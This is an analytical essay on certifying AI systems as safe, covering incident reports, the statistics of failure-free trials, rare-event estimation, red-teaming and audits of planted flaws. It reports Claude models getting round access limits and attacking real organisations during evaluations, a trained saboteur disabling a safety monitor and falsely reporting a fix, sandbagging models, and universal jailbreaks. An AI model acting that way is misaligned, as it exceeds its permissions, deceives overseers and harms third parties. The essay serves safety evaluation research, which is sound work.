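Of these three incidents, only the false tip fits well with the argument that an AI system can't be certified safe because its unsafe behaviours can't all be listed in advance, and it did the least damage. A certifier with a complete list of hazards could still have approved the ChatGPT update, because the company had no measurements of the fault to show. The certifier could also have approved OpenAI's test environment by trusting barriers that didn't hold.

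Most of the failures in Anthropic's other reports also seem to have had causes other than a missing hazard list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the false tip, groups the company's recent cases into four categories. In two of them, the model got round a limit, either on data that required a fee or an access token or on the use of its tool for fetching web pages. Someone had already seen a need for those limits. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

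Anthropic had also reported more serious incidents in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in documents about earlier models.

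These cases can't support percentages, because the companies chose which incidents to look for and which to publish. Unlisted harms are probably underrepresented. People notice an explosion whether or not anyone predicted it, but they may not notice a software harm unless they are looking for it. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within two days of finishing the release. The police in Philadelphia heard about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. A slow harm, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, might never appear in an incident report. So although accident records tend to exaggerate the gaps in a chemical plant's hazard list, they may well understate those in an AI developer's.

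### What incident reports add to a certificate

A certificate reflects what the certifier knew when signing it, and incident reports can reveal what was missing. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It began the search two days later and by the next day had found its three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

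The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it only when collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the four known incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing transcripts from models in its own family and might share their blind spots.

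Reports also lead developers to correct their systems and sometimes their own explanations. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, according to Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026), the company decided it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Brinsa also quotes Anthropic as admitting, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

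It's harder to tell whether a correction has worked. When Anthropic put two newer models into a simulated copy of one incident, they took harmful actions much less often than the original model had, but still "at concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also replayed an incident from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and newer models started the attack in at most 13% of runs, compared with 83% for the original model. The institute pointed out that the newer models also talk about being evaluated far more often, and thought it unclear whether they had become safer or had merely recognised the test.

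If a correction isn't enough, the developer can withdraw the system. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing the update, and the process took about a day. A certifier can also suspend a certificate, and some regulators require companies to keep monitoring a product for problems after approval. Brinsa suggests that an approval should cover a particular combination of model, permissions and safeguards. The approval would then be reopened if an agent that was supposed to be isolated turned out to have internet access, even if the model hadn't changed.

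Learning from accidents works well when the first accident is tolerable. Suppose a system has 50 unlisted hazards, each of which does $1 million of damage the first time it causes an accident and is then permanently fixed by the developer. The total damage from these hazards can't exceed $50 million, however long the system stays in use. But if one of them would kill a million people in its first accident, fixing it afterwards could only prevent later deaths.

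Even a small harm may be impossible to undo. In one of the July incidents, Claude published malicious software on a public site, which removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it, and Claude had obtained one company's access credentials. Removing the software prevented further installations but didn't take back the credentials. Developers who publish a model's parameters face the same problem because they can't recall downloaded copies.

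Sometimes a minor accident gives warning of a major one. One investigator of the attack on Hugging Face called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last. Developers who act on such a warning may prevent something much worse. But they can't count on getting one, because an agent might cause a catastrophe at its first serious attempt, or hide its earlier attempts. For such harm, a certifier has to rely on limits on what the system can reach and on tests in which the harm has never occurred.

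## What trials without a failure show

A certifier can use a test in which nothing goes wrong to put an upper limit on how often a system does harm, provided that the tester draws uses of the system at random and a reviewer recognises harm whenever it occurs. Nobody has to list the possible harms beforehand. For example, the reviewer needn't have thought of false murder tips, as long as they would object on seeing one.

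### The rule of three

Suppose a system does harm in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a run of luck would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The hospital that saw no leak in 10,000 tests of its records agent can say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks in at most 0.03% of requests like those it tested. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, it could still leak about 110 times a year.

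The 95% means that an agent with a true rate above 0.03% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 0.03%. Someone who had good reason before the test to think the agent was prone to leaks should be less than 95% sure afterwards that its rate is that low.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts that ask for harmful things. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate is at most 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time.

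Kaur also uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's mind. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. The "unsafe" model has a harm rate of p, and the "safe" one has half that rate. With 520 clean prompts and p at one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, since a ratio of 1 is none. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower to approve release.

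| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials needed so that it passes less than 5% of the time | Clean trials needed to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The numbers in the last column are high partly because the two models are so similar. If the alternative were a model that never did harm, half as many trials would be enough. Either way, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for harm that happens once in 100 uses but not for harm that happens once in 10,000.

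For common harms, a test can be reassuring even if it finds a failure. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 or half that, a single harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, which would produce between two and three on average, while the higher rate would produce about five. But if a harm must never happen, a single case that a tester can reproduce is enough to show that the model is capable of it.

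All these figures assume that the reviewer notices every harm. If a reviewer catches four in five harms of every kind, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, which a tester can easily allow for. No such correction works for a harm that reviewers can never recognise in a transcript, such as a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

### Trials that resemble one another

The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Sending the same prompt 520 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Benchmarks are less extreme, but their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the others.

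The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

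Developers don't always publish the data needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested it on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and counted four prompts as having produced a harmful response. A reasonable estimate from this is that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts produce harmful responses. But the rate per answer matters more to users, and the report doesn't include how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

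Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants have the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a reactor's safety-protection system and found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they report that when tests may be correlated, additional tests without a failure can eventually make an assessor less confident.

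A simple case shows how this counterintuitive result can happen. Suppose a hospital would accept an agent that leaks once in 10,000 requests, and thinks its agent is about that good. It also slightly suspects that its tests all exercise the same easy case, which even a bad agent would pass. If the tests were sound, an agent that was just good enough would leak about ten times in 100,000 runs on average, and would have about a one in 22,000 chance of never leaking. So if all 100,000 runs are clean, either the agent is far better than the hospital thought or the tests are too easy. If the hospital considered the first very unlikely before testing, it should now believe the second.

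### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

Testers often see several kinds of failure and want to know how likely they are to meet a kind they haven't seen. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this problem, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of kinds that occurred exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to predict how often a model will invent facts.

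The estimate works because each transcript in a pile of 10,000 can stand in for the next one. A transcript's kind of failure is absent from the other 9,999 exactly when that kind occurred once in the pile. The share of such transcripts therefore approximates the chance that the next transcript will contain a new kind of failure. If reviewers find 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Transcripts without a failure count as one very common kind.

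This comes close to measuring how much is missing from a list of failures without knowing what is missing. It is only an estimate, though, and a certifier would want a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues give one that holds for any mixture of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true chance of something new by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

where N is the number of transcripts. For 10,000 transcripts and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 0.051, or about 5 percentage points. The true chance could therefore be anything from zero to about 5.2%, which is useless for certifying that a harm is rare. To narrow the error to a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to read about 26 million transcripts.

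A certifier can get a tighter bound more simply. The chance of meeting a new kind of failure can't be higher than the overall failure rate. If those 12 were the only failures in the 10,000 transcripts, the standard 95% upper limit on that rate is about 0.19%. The certifier could also draw a second sample of 10,000. If it contains no new kinds of failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of meeting one.

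Neither bound accounts for how bad a new failure might be. A misspelt name and a fatal overdose each count as one kind. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures. If they treat every email to a wrong recipient as the same kind of failure, they will find few kinds that occur only once, but if they distinguish the emails by recipient and content, nearly every failure may be the only one of its kind.

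In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) try to apply this reasoning to the situations a system meets in use, but the same difficulty arises. They define a system's blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations that appear fewer than some number of times in its data. With a threshold of five, they put it at about 95% for wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing, and at about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

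These figures depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided the data. The blind-spot mass rose when they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, and the 95% figure comes from a still finer division. They also calculated the blind-spot mass from observed frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero, so it includes only the share of the data in situations with one to four examples. A system may also perform well in situations that are rare in its data. The measure is more useful for deciding where to collect more data than for estimating how often a system will fail.

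### A million years of testing

Engineers ran into the limits of tests without a failure long before language models existed. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

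Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

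Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, programmers removed six bugs from a program, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first removal and 0.08% after the last. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

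Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if an observer starts with no particular opinion about a system, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the system even odds of surviving another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of surviving another billion.

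An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe the claim before testing starts. Good grounds for such a belief might include a very simple design or small changes to a trusted one. A developer's record provides limited support. If a company's last eight systems were all safe enough and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 90% chance of being safe enough, provided it is similar to the others.

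Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough to reach the aircraft standard. Language models have some of this advantage, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. By the rule of three, it takes three million trials without harm to show that harm happens less than once in a million uses, and a large company could produce that many answers. But Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. If an automated judge raises a false alarm once in 1,000 answers, someone has to check about 3,000 alarms to confirm that all three million answers were harmless.

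Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject almost 20 years later and noticed the same change. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result was correct. They also complained that people quoted their work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it changes as technology improves.

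### Estimating rates too low to observe

Even a failure rate of one in a million matters for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so that rate would mean more than 2,500 failures daily. Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates from far fewer trials than the rule of three requires.

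A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may not do so again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round their training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For the best of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

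Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model would give a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in ten. Each such answer from the altered model then counts as a thousandth of an answer. In 500 tries, the altered model gives it about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 of an answer, and 0.05/500 is one in 10,000, the original model's rate. The researchers can make this correction because they can calculate how probable each answer is under both versions. Using 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, they got matching estimates.

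In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's parameters instead. They estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, though only on small models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate, their estimates for the rarest events on GPT-2 Small were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Such estimates are crude, but a certifier may only need to know whether something happens once in a million uses or once in a billion.

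Importance sampling can give false reassurance if the altered model constantly produces one kind of harmful answer but hardly ever produces another that is just as likely in the original. A typical run will then miss the second kind, and the estimate will be too low. Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, drop some of the ordinary ones and copy those that seem to be heading towards harm. They weight each answer so that the copying doesn't distort the estimate. If the definition of harm later changes, the researchers can apply the new definition to the answers they already have, which would help when reviewers notice a harm they hadn't thought of.

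These methods apply to one prompt at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt in the small set, they estimate the probability that the model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then plot the ten highest probabilities in order, on a scale where the points lie roughly on a straight line, and extend the line to predict the highest probability in the larger set.

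On that scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester can therefore predict that users will see harmful answers even if none appeared in testing.

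When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they predicted how dangerous the single worst prompt would be, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time. Because they had to check their forecasts, they never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and a large chatbot receives far more prompts than those forecasts covered. A certifier who relied on such a forecast would need to leave a wide margin for error.

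All these researchers first chose a behaviour and a way to detect or score it. Yang and colleagues need a yes-or-no test for the event, plus a second signal to guide the altered model towards it. Angell and colleagues use a general judge of harmful answers, so they don't need a list of specific behaviours. But they make the model less safe by weakening its tendency to refuse, which does little to bring out harm unrelated to refusal. An agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake might never appear in their sample. The new methods make it much easier to measure a harm that someone has thought of, but to find other harms, a certifier still depends on ordinary sampling and on reviewers who can recognise harm when they see it.

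### When use differs from the test

Every bound so far applies only to uses like those in the test. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 test requests were all typed, but nine in ten real requests arrive as scanned letters, and the agent leaks a record whenever it reads a scan. The agent would pass every test and leak a record in 90% of real requests. Testing a million more typed requests wouldn't reveal the problem. Kaur argues more generally that without some assumption linking the test to the use, a clean result places no upper limit on harm in use.

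Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. On a measure of shared wording, the similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. On a measure closer to meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

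This comparison is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks, because they are meant to imitate people who want to misuse a model, while the real queries come from ordinary users. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks even if they don't resemble everyday conversation. Nobody has been able to check, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Prompts can also differ in wording without differing in how often they lead to harm. But a developer who cites a benchmark result with no failures as evidence about everyday use needs some reason to think the result applies there.

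A certifier can sometimes supply that reason. If no type of request is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the rate of harm in use is at most k times the rate in the test, and the rule of three becomes 3k/n. With 10,000 clean trials and k equal to 10, the bound is 0.3%. The certifier doesn't need a list of harms for this, but does need to know a lot about how people will use the system. The assumption fails if even one type of request occurs in use but not in the test, as the scanned letters did. For an agent with a single job, the hospital could look through last year's requests to see which types to include, but past requests are a weaker guide for a general-purpose chatbot because people keep finding new uses for it.

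Testing on real use helps. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past conversations or a trial with a small group of users, and continuing to monitor the system after release. The hospital could let its agent draft replies to real requests for a month, with a clerk approving each one, and then apply the rule of three to the drafts. The result would still hold only for that hospital and that month. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for some users than for others, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one setting into a figure for another.

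Users may also change their behaviour because of the system. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking. If one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions, a fair sample of prompts will show a rate of about one in a million. Once somebody finds that prompt and posts it online, everyone who copies it can get the instructions, and the rate in the sample is no longer a good guide to how many people will.

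## What a failed adversarial search shows

Testers can also search for such prompts themselves. In an adversarial search, a tester tries to make a system do harm, learns from each failed attempt, and continues until they succeed or run out of time or money. People usually call this red-teaming when the tester plays an attacker, and auditing when the tester looks for bad tendencies that a model may show without an attacker. Adversarial search is the most practical reply to the argument from the missing list. One commenter on Manheim's post made this reply, citing the Alignment Research Center's failure to get dangerous behaviour out of GPT-4.

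### Looking for harm without a list

A searcher must be able to recognise harm, have a way to provoke it, and have a reason to keep trying. Suppose the hospital hires a security firm to get any patient's record out of its agent, by any route, and pays only if the firm succeeds. Nobody has to write down how a leak might happen, because both the hospital and the firm can recognise a leaked record. The firm may find a route that the hospital would never have thought of.

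Evaluators sometimes recognise a harm while testing for something else. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its staff didn't need a rule about attacking strangers to see that something had gone wrong.

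This approach misses some harms. For example, the security firm can't provoke a slow dependence on the agent in a week. Testers may also have little incentive to search thoroughly. A firm on a flat fee may stop after a day, and a developer's own staff may want the launch to go ahead. Kaur argues that independent evaluation can remove this conflict of interest but better methods can't.

Searchers may also see harm where there is little. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a motive for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. *Gram* attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which the models overdid the role-playing or pursued the goal too hard. A reviewer then has to judge whether a model that misbehaves in a simulation would do the same in real use.

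### The odds after a failed campaign

Failure to find harm is evidence of safety if the search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and probably failed against a safe one. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in a safe one. In Kaur's analysis, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

The second probability is rarely zero, because searchers raise false alarms and a system with acceptable risk can still occasionally do harm.

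Suppose the hospital thinks its agent is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and hires a firm with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. If the firm finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9 and the probability that the agent is unsafe falls to 10%. A second failed campaign lowers it to about 1.2%. If the firm would catch only half of unsafe agents, one failed campaign lowers the probability from 50% to about 36%.

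| Chance of finding harm in an unsafe system | Chance of finding harm in a safe system | Probability of "unsafe" after one failed campaign | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Developers often publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts to break a model that succeed. Three rows of the table have the same success rate against unsafe systems, yet a failed search is strong evidence of safety in one and worthless as evidence in another. If a searcher finds fault with nearly every system, safe or unsafe, then failing to find one is little evidence that a system is safe.

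A searcher who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones gathers evidence efficiently, though. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign with the figures in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, if the prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. For rare harms, then, improving the search usually helps more than lengthening the benchmark.

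### Campaigns, prompts and positive controls

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. The prompts all depend on the same person's ideas, so if the expert is wrong about where the agent is weak, every prompt may miss. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting such prompts as separate trials. A certifier who counted ten conversations in the hospital's first campaign as ten campaigns would put the odds that the agent is unsafe at 1 to 3.5 billion, when the correct odds are 1 to 9.

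A second search counts as a separate trial only if someone else starts again without knowing what the first searcher tried. Even then, two firms may have read the same manuals and so miss the same flaws. Suppose half of the unsafe agents that one firm misses have a flaw that no firm's methods would find. Two failed searches would then lower the probability that the agent is unsafe to about 6%, compared with 1.2% if the searches were independent.

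Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, because the failed campaign cannot reveal it. The hospital could build a copy of its agent that leaks a record whenever a request mentions a lawyer, and count how many firms find the leak. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the flaw. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that everyone already accepts as safe.

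Anthropic's scan of its own transcripts found all four of the incidents that the company already knew about, which serves as a rough positive control. But four is a small sample, and a scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also reports that all four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of incident.

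Nobody can measure q₁ directly for a flaw that nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant one. But one person can plant a flaw and have auditors look for it without telling them what it is. Auditors who regularly succeed can evidently find flaws they hadn't listed in advance. Whether they would also find flaws that training produces by accident depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble the accidental ones.

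### Audits of models with planted flaws

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting the scoring, and to conceal that goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The same people can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the goal.

AI agents can start afresh every time, so the company later gave them the same challenge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early guess. When many worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the hidden-goal game while developing this agent, so 42% may overstate its ability. A different agent, built to search broadly for worrying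 behaviour, brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to spot them.

*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts.

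Success also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Some models had learned their flaw from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and *AuditBench* used two methods to train them not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. A certifier doesn't know which group a new model's flaws would resemble. If q₁ is 22.2%, a failed audit lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%, and even that drop assumes no false alarms. *AuditBench* can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a flaw and the agent always had to name ten candidates.

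Agents sometimes missed the flaw even when they had the evidence. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery. People who rely on recognising harm can likewise mistake an unfamiliar harm for a familiar one.

Two other studies included harmless models, which makes it possible to count false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the fault was fixed. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who normally audits Anthropic's models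 before release reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but in the overall summary it was lost among many examples of more ordinary misbehaviour. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts himself. Three out of three is also a small sample, since an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three 5% of the time. These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so they are a positive control for the easiest case.

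In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that sandbagged, or concealed an ability during a test. An opposing team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave some of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and cleared one of the sandbaggers, so a clean result in that game was, if anything, grounds for suspicion. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

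Taylor and colleagues let the first team train the flaw directly into the models, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to find. They also warn that ten models (including those from an earlier practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the contrast with the saboteurs is large enough that a certifier who measured q₁ on models that don't hide and applied it to one that does could be badly overconfident.

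### Government and company red teams

AISI also tests models' safeguards against misuse. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, and it reports finding one in every system tested. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. AISI says the increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request.

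If a search succeeds against every system, a certifier can't use success to tell good safeguards from bad ones, but can still compare how much effort each search took. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break would deter a casual attacker but probably not a criminal group. The measured effort also depends on the methods available at the time of testing. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

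A verdict that a model is ready for release can change quickly. Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 ready and released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company had to disable the model for every customer to comply, and that it believed the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic added new safeguards, described in its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and users regained access on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

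Four weeks later, another search failed to break Fable 5. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost of less than $14,000. FAR.AI did break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

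The two models that FAR.AI broke serve as positive controls, because breaking them showed that its attacks could defeat some current safeguards. This makes the failure to break the other two much more informative than it would be alone. But that failure supports only the claim that this set of attacks had not produced a universal jailbreak up to that cost by July 2026. An attacker with $1 million or a technique from 2027 might do better.

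The results of searches for dangerous abilities also go out of date. AISI found that the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve in a test changed when it let them use more computing power, so a model's failure partly reflects how much the tester allowed. Newer models may also succeed where older ones failed. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult range AISI had built.

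People can disagree about whether a search has succeeded. Kovacs reports that when a researcher shared examples of what Fable 5 had supposedly produced, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is still fair to ask whether such answers count as a success. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that red teams usually stop as soon as a model produces harmful content, and rarely check whether anyone could use it or what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

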